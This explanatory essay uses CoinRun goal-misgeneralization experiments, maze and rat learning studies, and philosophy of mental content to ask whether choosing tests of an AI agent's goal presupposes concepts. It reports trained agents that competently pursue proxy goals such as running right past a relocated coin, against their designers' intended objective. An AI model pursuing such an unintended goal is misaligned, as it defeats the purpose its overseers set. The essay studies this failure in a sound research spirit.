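# Choosing the counterfactual tests that reveal an AI system's goal, and whether the choice presupposes concepts

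## The CoinRun agent and the tests that showed its goal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does in an environment, often a simulated one. The designers write a formula, the reward, that gives points for some outcomes and none for others, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The result is a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into actions and is now usually a neural network. A policy contains no explicit statement of the agent's goal, so researchers mostly have to infer the goal from behaviour. Behaviour in familiar surroundings tends to fit several goals, so they change the surroundings and watch what the agent does. They can't test every possible change, so they have to choose a few.

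The standard example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level, and the agent gets a reward only when the character reaches a coin at the far right. Monsters and other obstacles lie in between, and touching one is fatal. Software generates a practically unlimited supply of levels, which Cobbe and colleagues used to measure how well agents handle levels they had not trained on. An agent trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of those but only about two thirds of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the same network design solved about 98% of new ones.

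That agent had learned the game by the usual standard of machine learning. But the new levels came from the same generator as the old ones, and the coin was at the right-hand end of every level. The new levels were within the training distribution, the range of situations the agent meets in training. Testing the agent on more of these levels could not show whether it was pursuing the coin or the right-hand end.

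In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. The researchers then ran it, without further training, in levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally went past the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

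The designers trained the agent to get the coin, which was the intended objective. When its surroundings changed, the agent appeared to pursue a different reward, moving right, which Langosco and colleagues call its behavioural objective.

### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. Outside its training distribution, an agent stays competent but pursues something other than the intended objective, and so earns little reward. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible. The same CoinRun agent can also fail that way, for example when a change in the image's contrast corrupts what it sees, as Langosco and colleagues note in the slides for their conference talk. The distinction matters for safety because an incompetent agent can cause only accidents, whereas a competent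 one can use its skill to pursue the wrong goal.

Telling the two apart requires some way of saying that a policy is directed at a goal at all. The formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did. One explanation supposes that the policy pursues some reward function R, and averages over the candidates:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

Here η(R) is the prior probability of each candidate goal R, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would behave as observed. Under the rival explanation, the policy is a "device", a fixed set of responses with no goal, and averaging over possible devices in the same way gives p_dev(τ). A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average over its test trajectories. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each candidate goal given the observed behavior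 is proportional to p(τ | R) · η(R).

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they had constructed themselves. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths that headed for the goal's old square after the goal had moved, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. The definition should give these results, but the grid was an easy case because the candidate goals were essentially "go to this square", one for each accessible square. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, and that the calculations quickly become intractable in larger environments. They did no such calculation for CoinRun, and instead proposed a goal that seemed to explain the behaviour.

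In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the term so that it also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. Their definition adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, meaning roughly that a little extra tuning would get it to do so. An agent that could not reach a relocated coin, regardless of the goal it was trained to pursue, would not qualify. They say explicitly that a system can meet their definition without any internal representation of a goal.

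### Why the training levels fit several goals

A goal hypothesis is a possible answer to what a policy pursues, precise enough to predict behaviour. At least three are natural for the CoinRun agent: "get the coin", "go right" and "reach the end wall". They predict the same behaviour on a training level because the coin sits against the wall at the right-hand end, so an agent that follows any of them takes the same route and collects the full reward. Touching the coin also ends the episode, so training never shows whether the agent would have stopped there, kept going right or stayed by the wall.

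A proxy goal is one that usually rewards the same behaviour as the true goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. No amount of training on such a level can push an agent away from the proxy.

They also prove that a few distinguishing levels may not be enough. Suppose that a share α of the training levels distinguishes the two goals, and that returns run from 0 to 1. A policy that always follows the proxy loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training that stops within some margin ε of the best score can therefore settle on the proxy whenever α is no larger than ε. Whether this happens depends on which policies the network and the training algorithm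 tend to produce.

A counterfactual test puts the policy in a changed situation to see what it does. The test is discriminating if two or more goal hypotheses predict different behaviour in it. If the coin is on a ledge halfway along the level, "get the coin" predicts that the agent will detour to it, or turn back if it has overshot. "Go right" and "reach the end wall" both predict that the agent will keep running right. Moving the coin therefore distinguishes the intended goal from its two rivals, but not the rivals from each other. To distinguish those, Langosco and colleagues had to build an end wall that the agent could pass through. They acknowledge that other objectives might also explain the behaviour, and say that one plausible proxy is enough for their purposes.

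### How much the coin mattered

Some relocated coins don't help distinguish between possible goals. If the coin lands on the path that an agent would take anyway, the agent collects it whatever its goal, so a raw count of coins collected overstates how much the agent cares about them. Langosco and colleagues therefore measured how often an agent would run into the coin if the coin were invisible. Even with the coin always at the end in training, their agent missed relocated coins slightly less often than it would have if it couldn't see them.

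Later work makes this small edge look smaller. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that had memory, averaging over ten training runs. The agent's reward was nearly identical when they made the coin invisible. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent using the method of Langosco and colleagues and tested it on 50,000 levels with relocated coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude policy that only moved right, with or without a jump.

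The crude policy cannot avoid a monster, so the trained agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points may come entirely from staying alive longer, as Armstrong and colleagues suggest. Making the coin invisible is a cleaner control, because the agent keeps the same skills and loses only the sight of the coin. That comparison showed that the coin attracted the agent little, if at all. Armstrong and colleagues also show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

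A CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and released also passed the relocated coin unless it happened to run into it. Koch, under the forum name jbkjr, and Langosco report this test in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a June 2021 forum post that also describes the experiments above. Jacob Hilton pointed out in the comments that this agent had learned on an older version of the game with slightly different graphics, so the coin's position was not the only thing that had changed. Hilton still had "no doubt" that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

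Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with different shares of randomly placed coins, and found that randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels was enough to greatly reduce the failure rate. A commenter on the 2021 post, adamShimi, put the drop at about a factor of three, and noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins rose. Shah and colleagues instead placed coins uniformly over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the resulting agent went for coins anywhere in the level, even though it had never seen one in the left or middle part. Evidently the training levels do not have to resemble the test levels closely, as long as heading for the far end sometimes makes the agent miss its reward.

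The 2% figure has not carried over to other games. Langosco and colleagues tried no smaller share, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who varied the share from 0.001% to 10% in three maze games, found that the threshold differed between games. Ordinary training went wrong until about 10% of levels separated the cheese from the corner of the maze that the agent could confuse it with, but about 1% was enough when the agent could confuse the cheese with the dish it usually sat on. Both CoinRun remedies also require the trainer to know to vary the coin's position. According to Shah and colleagues, a core difficulty is that designers must anticipate all the relevant kinds of diversity before they deploy a system.

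### The cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues ran a companion experiment in a maze, where the agent gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they placed it at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They also tried varying the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This surprised them, because the corner no longer reliably predicted where the cheese was.

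Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a related agent, one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, in this case with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5-by-5 region. They collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4% of cases. Using three distances, two from the fork to the cheese and one from the corner to the cheese, raised the accuracy to 82.4%. The network went for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, and nearness to the cheese helped predict which. "It goes to the corner" is therefore too simple a description of this network, though a test with only a handful of relocated cheeses might easily have suggested that it always goes to the corner, or always to the cheese.

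The largest study so far suggests that an agent often has something steady enough to call a goal even outside its training distribution. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek objects of particular colours and shapes in small mazes, then offered each agent a choice between two objects, in all 276 pairings of 24 kinds. For each agent, they used some of the pairings to fit a single score for each object. In about 90% of the held-out pairings, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would pick more often, although the training had not required the agents to rank the objects consistently.

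The CoinRun and corner-cheese results are early demonstrations in small games, and the researchers set out to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues say that many of the examples they collected were designed to display goal misgeneralization, and so are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice. They would like someone to estimate what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training cause an agent to pursue the wrong goal when they vary.

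Many features of CoinRun can be varied, and the game has built-in settings for some of them. *ARROW* (2026), a paper on agents that learn one task after another, uses settings that remove the decorative backgrounds, make the graphics monochrome or stop the camera from following the character. Any of these changes would have put the agent in a new situation but left the coin at the right-hand wall, so "get the coin", "go right" and "reach the end wall" would all still have predicted that the agent would run to the same place.

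The test that worked came from the researchers' own ideas, not from a search through such changes. Koch and Langosco had each proposed demonstrating goal misgeneralization before there was an experiment, and their co-author Lee Sharkey thought of doing it in CoinRun. Evan Hubinger suggested the maze. The testers moved the coin and left the clouds and the colour of the floor alone. What did they need to have in mind to make that choice?

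## What it means for a choice of test to presuppose concepts

Langosco and colleagues clearly had the concept of a coin when they moved one. It is less clear whether they needed it, and their test worked without anyone assuming that the agent had the concept too. So the claim that choosing a test "presupposes concepts" could mean different things, depending on whose concepts they are, how rich they have to be, and at what step in the testing they come in.

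A concept here is a way of sorting things that can be reused in many different thoughts or hypotheses, so a reliable response to a stimulus isn't enough to show a concept. The tester's concepts (those of whoever designs the test) can differ from the system's concepts (those of the agent or animal being tested, if it has any). A tester can use the concept "coin" when testing an agent that has nothing like it, and an agent might respond to a pattern in the pixels that no tester has a word for.

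An agent's capacities can be more or less rich. At the least, an agent might just respond differently to different situations, acting one way with the coin in view and another way without it. An agent that treats thousands of different-looking levels alike because each has a wall ahead does more, since it sorts situations into kinds. A nameable concept is richer still, because the agent can use it in different tasks and thoughts. The richest capacity is having a thought with truth conditions, such as the thought that the coin is on the ledge, which is true or false depending on where the coin is. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed looking for attitudes to such thoughts inside AI systems.

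Concepts could also come in when someone invents a test, picks it from a list of possible tests, or describes the result. Suppose a program shuffles the objects in a thousand CoinRun levels and a researcher watches the agent play them. The shuffling doesn't require the concept of a coin, and neither does reporting how far right the agent got, but reporting that the agent ignored the coin does.

Every human tester has the concept of a coin, so the question is whether choosing the test requires anyone to use it. *Concept Possession Isn't Good Enough*, a post on a philosophy blog, makes a similar point about perception. It argues that little follows about a mental state from the concepts a person merely has, and that more follows from those the person must use to be in that state.

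### Representing something without having a concept of it

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003), a state has nonconceptual content if it represents the world in some way and its owner need not have the concepts that specify what it represents. Beliefs, by contrast, are supposed to require those concepts. If someone believes that their car is in the driveway, describing the same scene in terms of particle physics would misreport the belief, because that isn't how they think of it.

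Gareth Evans introduced the notion of nonconceptual content in 1982, for the information that the senses deliver before anyone applies concepts to it. Christopher Peacocke later argued that perception is more fine-grained than our concepts. People can see a precise shade of red, for instance, without having a concept of exactly that shade. David Marr's theory of vision provides a case closer to the tester's situation. It includes early visual states that register "zero-crossings", a technical notion used in finding edges in an image. Ordinary perceivers don't have this concept, but the scientist needs it to say what the states register.

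Heck (2000), in *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"*, defended Evans's basic idea and separated two claims within it. On the state view, a perception and a belief could have the same content, but only the belief requires its owner to have the relevant concepts. On the content view, the two have different kinds of content. As the blog post *Yes, We Can* notes, the usual arguments from fine-grained experience and from animals and infants support at most the state view. José Luis Bermúdez and Josefa Toribio have replied that the state view needs the content view to support it, because if believing something requires concepts and perceiving it doesn't, the natural explanation is that the contents differ.

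Testers don't need to settle that dispute. The state view alone lets them describe an agent's internal state as being about the end wall without crediting the agent with the concept of a wall.

The question of what it takes to have a concept is harder to avoid. Evans proposed a demanding standard, the generality constraint, on which someone who can think that *a* is F must be able to use the same ability to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. On a much thinner view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also considers, having the concept of an F requires only the ability to tell Fs from other things, or to act suitably towards them. The maze network that went for nearby cheese would have the concept of cheese on this thinner view. On Evans's standard it probably wouldn't, since nobody has shown that it can do anything with cheese except approach it. Running it through more mazes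 of the same kind wouldn't settle which standard is right.

### Davidson and Dennett on ascribing goals

Donald Davidson held that having a goal takes concepts, and that having concepts takes language. He argued for this mainly in the essays "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). Roughly, his argument is that an action has a goal in the full sense only if a desire, and a belief about how to satisfy it, together explain the action. Each belief depends on many others, so a dog can't believe that a cat went up the oak without believing many other things about cats and trees. We also can't tell from its barking whether it thinks of the oak as an oak, as a tree or as the thing it barked at yesterday. A believer must also be capable of surprise, which for Davidson means realising that something one believed was false. That takes the concept of a belief, and Davidson thought that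 only creatures who interpret one another's speech could have that concept.

If Davidson is right, neither a rat nor the CoinRun agent literally has a goal. Davidson granted that someone might have no better way to explain a heat-seeking missile's behaviour than to suppose it wants to destroy an aeroplane, but the usefulness of that explanation doesn't mean the missile wants anything.

The weak point in Davidson's argument is the step about surprise. In Renée Baillargeon's drawbridge experiment, infants got used to seeing a screen swing through 180 degrees. They then looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through an object behind it. Evidently they expected the object to stop the screen, and nothing suggests that they were thinking about their own beliefs. Davidson could say that this isn't surprise in the required sense, but he would then need another reason to think that a creature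 without the richer kind of surprise has no goals.

Daniel Dennett's standard for having beliefs and goals is much weaker, and a chess program that guards its queen easily meets it. An observer who takes what Dennett called the intentional stance treats a system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. If these predictions are reliable over a wide range of behaviour, then for Dennett the system has those beliefs and goals, and no further fact about its insides or about language is needed.

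The best-known objection to this kind of view is Ned Block's. In 1981 he imagined a machine with a stored list of sensible replies for every possible conversation of a certain length. It would pass any conversational test of that length, but it seems to have no intelligence beyond that of the people who wrote the list. Dennett answered that no physical machine could hold such a list. That answer may work for conversation, but a stored table of moves for a small grid is easy to build, and it could look as purposeful as any agent. Langosco and colleagues' "device" explanation is meant to cover cases like this.

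Rival hypotheses about the system's goal predict its behavior equally well on the training levels, so predictive success there can't be the standard for choosing between them. The predictions also have to hold in changed surroundings, and someone has to decide which changes count.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese. Does it want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it run to cream cheese? In their view, a measure of goal-directedness reveals only how well a system fits the framework someone has used to model it, and so can't be objective. Their examples don't support a claim that strong, because whether the mouse would run to cream cheese is a fact about the mouse. The framework affects which of these facts a researcher checks and what the researcher calls the resulting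 pattern.

Davidson and Dennett would disagree about whether the CoinRun agent has a goal, but their disagreement does not affect how Langosco and colleagues decided to move the coin. The tester might need concepts to choose the test even if the system has none.

### Whether rats learn a place or a turn

Psychologists studying rats faced the CoinRun problem about seventy years before CoinRun. A rat that always starts at the same point in a maze and finds food after turning right may have learned to turn right, or it may have learned where the food is. Clark Hull's theory of habits supported the first explanation, and Edward Tolman's theory that animals learn the layout of their surroundings supported the second.

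Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish compared the two in 1946. Goodman (2021) recounts in *Place vs. Response Learning* that they began with three hypotheses. Training might dispose a rat to follow a path with a certain look (such as a pattern of knotholes), to turn right at the junction, or to head for the place where the food is (such as "under the window"). They dropped the first hypothesis because earlier work suggested that rats had trouble using such cues.

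Tolman and colleagues then ran rats in a cross-shaped maze, starting them from two opposite arms. For one group, the place rats, the food stayed in the same arm, so the correct turn depended on the starting arm. For the other group, the turn rats, the food moved with the start, so the same turn was always correct. The rats had to make ten runs in a row without an error. According to Whyte (2009), in *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats*, all the place rats succeeded, but only three of the eight turn rats did so within 72 trials. Williams (1974), in *An Application of Geometric Principles to the Place-Versus-Response Issue*, says the place rats took eight trials or fewer, presumably not counting the ten errorless runs. Tolman and colleagues concluded that rats can learn either task, but that heading for the goal is "simpler and more primitive" than turning right.

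This design measured which task rats learn faster. In 1948, Hugh Blodgett and McCutchan ran an experiment closer to the CoinRun test. They trained rats from a single start to a single food location, so the same turn always led to the same place. The only landmark was a reflective disc outside the maze. When they moved the disc to the other side of the room, most of the rats kept making the same turn.

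The answer can even change during training. In a 1996 experiment, Packard and McGaugh trained rats from one arm of a maze and then tested them from the opposite one. After 28 training trials, more of the normal rats went to the old place than repeated the old turn, but after another 28, more repeated the turn.

The experimenters used the concepts "place" and "turn", since they would otherwise have had little reason to start a rat from the opposite arm. But these concepts also limited what they found out. As Whyte explains, Blodgett and two colleagues objected in 1949 that the place rats in Tolman's maze always left the junction in the same compass direction, whichever arm they had started from, so they might have learned "go east". Tolman and colleagues had not listed direction among their three hypotheses, and their maze didn't separate it from place.

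Blodgett's team separated place from direction by sliding the whole maze sideways between trials. The rats trained to go to a fixed place then made significantly more errors than any other group. When Skinner and colleagues tried the same idea in 2003, most of the place rats never reached the required 18 correct runs out of 20. They did much better when the experimenters rotated the maze instead, and learned the place task as quickly as the turn and direction tasks were learned. Perhaps the rats hadn't noticed that the maze had slid. So rats can learn places, but the 1946 comparison was weaker evidence for this than it seemed.

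A rat that succeeded at place learning turned right from one start and left from the other, and ended up in the same arm. It must have grouped the two situations together by something other than the turn, though that may have been direction rather than place. Evidence from the brain also suggests that the distinction between place and turn isn't only the experimenters' way of talking. Packard and McGaugh temporarily shut down either the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus in some of their rats, and the results indicated that place learning depends on the hippocampus and turn learning on the caudate nucleus.

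These experiments don't meet Evans's standard because they tested only the search for a reward. A rat would also have to use its grasp of the same location for other purposes, such as avoiding it after a shock. Frank Restle reviewed the controversy in 1957 and concluded that rats are by nature neither place learners nor turn learners, but use whatever relevant cues are available. They tend to learn places in a room full of visible objects and turns in uniform surroundings. "Place learner" may therefore describe a rat's behavior in a particular room better than it describes a general trait of the rat.

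### When the result gets its name

Tolman went further and said that rats have expectations. In a companion experiment, *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut* (Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish, 1946), 56 rats learned to cross a round table, go through an alley and follow a bent path to food that had a lamp just behind it. The experimenters then blocked the alley and offered a fan of new paths, twelve of them full length. Three rats made no choice. Of the other 53, 19 (36%) took the path that ended about four inches from where the food had been. An even spread over the twelve paths would have put about 8% on each.

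The experimenters had decided in advance that a rat "expects food at location L" if, when it is hungry and finds its usual path blocked, it takes the path that points straight to L. They said openly that this was a decision about words and so neither true nor false. The experiment could only show whether any rats fitted the definition. The concept of expectation came entirely from the experimenters, who introduced it when they described the result.

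But Tolman and colleagues also claimed that the rats had "abstract knowledge" of the food's location, like that of a person who has read that there is bread in the kitchen. No definition could establish this claim about the rats, and a rat that simply ran towards the lamp would also have fitted the definition. They answered that the lamp looked much the same from the two neighbouring paths, which only five rats took. This reply is reasonable, but moving the lamp would have answered the objection better. Later results were also discouraging. Williams describes an experiment by Gentry, Brown and Kaplan, with up to nine training sessions, that found no significant preference for the short cut. In another, by Kendler and Gasser, only 5.6% of the rats took it.

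Even describing a response as "turn right" already sorts different movements into one kind. In an autobiographical essay reprinted in *Edward Chace Tolman* (Ritchie, 1964), Tolman says that psychology should define a response by how it changes the animal's relation to its surroundings, not by its muscular details. A rat can turn right at a run or at a crawl, using its muscles differently each time. Similarly, "moved right" in CoinRun covers both running and jumping to the right.

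### The frog and the pellet

A frog snaps at a passing fly, but also at a small dark pellet moved across its view. In the 1950s, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues recorded signals from the frog's optic nerve and found fibres that responded best to small, dark, moving objects. They also remarked that a frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move. The state behind the snap could be about small dark moving things, or it could be about flies, and the frog makes mistakes.

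On a simple dispositional theory, a state is about whatever would trigger it. In the pellet test, the pellet triggers the frog's snap, so the state isn't about flies alone. Even on this theory, the tester has to decide which conditions to test in, because a fragile glass may survive a fall if it's packed in foam, and a frightened frog may not snap at all. Tugby, a philosopher who writes on dispositions, has pointed out that attempts to analyse goals by counterfactuals closely parallel attempts to analyse dispositions that way.

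Jerry Fodor identified a deeper difficulty, the disjunction problem. If a state is about everything that would trigger it, then the frog's state is about flies-or-pellets, and snapping at a pellet is not a mistake. If a shadow also triggers it, the state is about flies-or-pellets-or-shadows. Every apparent error becomes one more thing the state correctly represents, so the theory leaves no room for error. Each surprising test result would only widen the goal the tester attributes to an agent, and the agent could never count as pursuing a goal but misidentifying its object.

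Fodor's answer was that errors depend on correct cases and not the other way round. A cow on a dark night may make someone think "horse", but only because horses do. If horses didn't prompt the thought, cows wouldn't either, but horses would still prompt it if cows stopped doing so. This test is itself a counterfactual, about which other counterfactuals would still hold if something changed. In the frog's case, it seems to favour small dark moving things over flies, because a fly triggers the snap only by looking like one of them.

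Other philosophers argued that what a state is about depends on the biological function, set by evolutionary history, of the mechanisms that make or use it. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* describes how Ruth Millikan and David Papineau developed this approach in the mid-1980s as an alternative to theories based on correlation. Millikan focused on the mechanism that uses the signal, here the snapping and swallowing, which survived because it put food in frogs' stomachs. On her view, the state is about frog food, so the frog misrepresents the pellet. Karen Neander also appealed to evolved function, but focused on the mechanism that produces the signal, whose function is to respond to small, dark, moving things. On her view, the frog represents the pellet correctly, even though eating it does the frog no good.

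Fodor objected that natural selection can't determine which of these descriptions is right. If nearly all the small dark moving things in the frog's past were flies, a mechanism for catching small dark moving things would have done as well as one for catching flies. The frog's past would then be like CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the wall. Defenders of Millikan can answer that flies helped frogs survive because they were nutritious, not because they were dark. This answer separates food from dark things, but it doesn't rule out Neander's choice of mechanism.

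These theories would also assign different goals to the CoinRun agent. Its goal is to reach the right-hand end if goals depend on what it would do now. On Millikan's theory, with reward in place of survival, running right has the function of getting the coin, because getting the coin earned the reward. The agent is then failing at its original goal when it runs past a relocated coin, much as the frog fails when it swallows a pellet. Langosco and colleagues define an agent's goal by its present dispositions. That is sensible if the aim is to predict what an agent will do once it is released, but the result of moving the coin doesn't by itself show that the definition is right.

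The choice of theory also affects which tests are worth running. Someone who cares about present dispositions will change the agent's surroundings, while someone who cares about function will want to change its history and ask whether the same behaviour would have developed if that behaviour had stopped being useful. Researchers can't rerun the evolution of frogs, but they can retrain a game-playing agent. Langosco and colleagues came close to such a test when they placed coins randomly during training, which mostly stopped the agent from running past them.

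Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* still gives indeterminate functions as the main objection to such accounts, and *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to deal with the problem since 1986. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports a conversation with three philosophers who thought no one had properly solved the disjunction problem, though its author thought the theories had made important progress.

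### Five theses about tests and concepts

The claim that choosing a test presupposes concepts can mean any of the theses below, which are ordered roughly from weak to strong. The stronger theses don't always imply the weaker ones. The tester's-concept thesis could be true of an agent that has no concepts, and the system's-concept thesis could be true even if a program picked the tests at random.

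| Thesis | What it claims | Whose concepts | How rich | At which step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording thesis | A test yields a result only if some differences in behaviour count and others don't. | Tester's | A bare difference in response | Describing the result |
| Sorting thesis | Picking a few tests from many requires some division of situations into kinds. | Tester's, or built into a program | A division into kinds | Choosing among tests |
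| Tester's-concept thesis | Finding a test that separates two goals requires someone to use a concept of at least one of them. | Tester's | A nameable concept | Inventing or choosing the test |
| System's-concept thesis | A test reveals a goal only if the system has the concepts that state the goal. | System's | A nameable concept | Describing the result |
| System's-thought thesis | A test reveals a goal only if the system has beliefs and desires about it, as Davidson required. | System's | A thought with truth conditions | Describing the result |

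## The argument that a test needs a hypothesis about the goal

There is a simple argument for the tester's-concept thesis, the claim that finding a test that separates two goals requires someone to use a concept of at least one of them. It has five premises:

1. A trained agent's behaviour on its training levels fits many goals.
2. Researchers can try only a few of the endlessly many possible changes to those levels.
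3. A change separates two goals only if they predict different behaviour under it.
4. Choosing such a change for a reason requires representing the rival goals.
5. Representing a goal requires concepts.

If all five premises are true, anyone who chooses a discriminating test for a reason is using concepts of the goals the test separates. This conclusion is only about the tester and could hold even if the agent had no concepts. Premises 1 and 2 are the reasons someone has to choose, and premise 3 is the standard a good choice must meet. Only premises 4 and 5 involve concepts, so the dispute is mainly about them.

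### The permeable wall

After Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, two explanations of their agent's behaviour remained, "go right" and "reach the end wall". To distinguish the two, they let the agent pass through the end wall. An agent seeking the wall should then stay beside it, or come back after overshooting, while an agent heading right should keep going.

The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on how often the agent would stop is about 2.6%.

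A different part of the network did seem to favour the wall. Langosco and colleagues had used an actor-critic method, in which one output of the network, the actor, chooses the moves and another, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses these estimates to adjust the actor. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also calculated which pixels affected the estimate most, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

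In a typical run through the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training, but the agent kept running. So the critic's estimates fitted "reach the wall" while the actor's moves fitted "go right", although both had learned from the same levels. A researcher who looked only at the critic would have mispredicted the agent's behaviour.

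Nobody would have built that wall without suspecting that it mattered. Someone who wanted more varied levels might have changed the scenery or added monsters, but would have had little reason to let the character walk through the end of the level. This is good evidence that a hypothesis can lead to a test people would otherwise overlook, though it doesn't show that a hypothesis is the only way to find such a test.

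The result also depended on how precisely the researchers had stated the hypothesis. They predicted that an agent seeking the wall would stay or return, which follows if the goal is to be at the wall. But Langosco and colleagues also describe the rival goal as moving towards "a tall, left-facing wall", which gives little basis for predicting what the agent would do once the wall is behind it. The test is therefore stronger evidence against the goal of staying at the wall than against wall-related goals in general.

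### Objections to the premises

Many goals fit the training behaviour (premise 1), but some may be more likely than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal, or that reward the agent more often along the way. If researchers understood these tendencies well enough, they could work out an agent's goal from its training and might not need a test, but their understanding is still far from sufficient. The actor and the critic in the CoinRun agent were trained on the same levels and shared much of their network, yet they came to favour different things. A general preference for simple goals doesn't explain why one favoured the wall and the other didn't.

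Premise 2 still applies when a simulator can run tests quickly, because a large number of levels can cover only a few kinds of change. Armstrong and colleagues ran their agent on 50,000 levels with relocated coins, but all of those levels had an ordinary end wall. Thirty features that can each be on or off give more than a billion combinations. A program also can't switch on a permeable wall unless that wall is among the features, and here the researchers had to add it to the game.

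Premise 3, that two goals must predict different behaviour, looks true almost by definition. The critic experiment is a partial exception, because the 950 images helped show what the critic valued without the agent making a move. The premise covers this case if "behaviour" includes anything the tester can record, even numbers inside the network. A more serious difficulty is that a goal predicts nothing by itself. For example, "get the coin" predicts a detour only if the agent can recognise and reach the coin.

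One objection to premise 4 is that a tester could follow the rule "change whatever stayed the same in training". The coin was always at the right-hand end in training, so the tester would move it, and would have a good reason for doing so, without having thought of "go right" or any other goal.

A defender of the argument can answer that too many things stayed the same. The character always started on the left, gravity pulled downwards, walls were solid, and the coin looked like a coin. The rule doesn't settle which of these to change first, or whether "the coin's position" is one feature or several (its height, its distance from the start, its distance from the wall). An idea of what the agent might be pursuing helps the tester choose among them. This answer is convincing when the list is long and each test is slow, but if the list has ten items and each test takes a minute, the tester can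 try them all.

The phrase "for a reason" is also ambiguous. If it means "because these two goals predict different behaviour here", then premise 4 is true but nearly trivial, since anyone who chooses a test because it separates two goals must represent those goals. The more interesting claim is that testers can't reliably find tests that separate goals in any other way. Whether that is true depends on how well the other ways work, which researchers can only find out by trying them.

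Premise 4 is also slightly too strong. Someone who moves the coin needs the idea that the agent may be after the coin, and must suspect that something else may explain its behaviour, but needn't know what that something else is. The tester's-concept thesis therefore requires a concept of only one of the goals. A tester who wants to know which rival is correct, as Langosco and colleagues did when they built the wall, needs more.

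As for premise 5, a computer can represent a goal very simply. On the 20-by-20 grid that Langosco and colleagues used to check their definition, each candidate goal was a reward of 1 on one square and 0 on all the others. A program can store that as a row of numbers and calculate the shortest path to the rewarded square. It would be odd to say that the program had a concept of the place.

CoinRun is harder because the levels all differ and no fixed set of coordinates picks out "the end wall" in all of them, so something else has to group the end walls of 100,000 levels together. A person does this with the concept of a wall, but a second neural network could presumably learn to do it from labelled pictures. That network has the concept if having it only takes the ability to tell walls from other things, but probably not by Gareth Evans's standard, which requires being able to use the concept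 in many different thoughts. So, at least when a program chooses the tests, premise 5 is plausible if having a concept takes only the ability to tell things apart, and doubtful if it takes what Evans requires.

### Earlier forms of the argument

Philosophers of science made much the same argument about observation in general. Karl Popper (1962), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, recalls telling physics students in Vienna to observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. Popper concluded that observing always requires a task, an interest or a problem, and that describing an observation requires some way of classifying things as similar.

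Carl Hempel argued similarly against the idea that science begins by collecting all the facts. *Recent Problems of Induction*, a set of lecture notes on his work, quotes his warning that this collecting would be aimless and endless. Classifying the facts afterwards would be no easier, because the criteria for doing so normally come from hypotheses about how the facts are connected.

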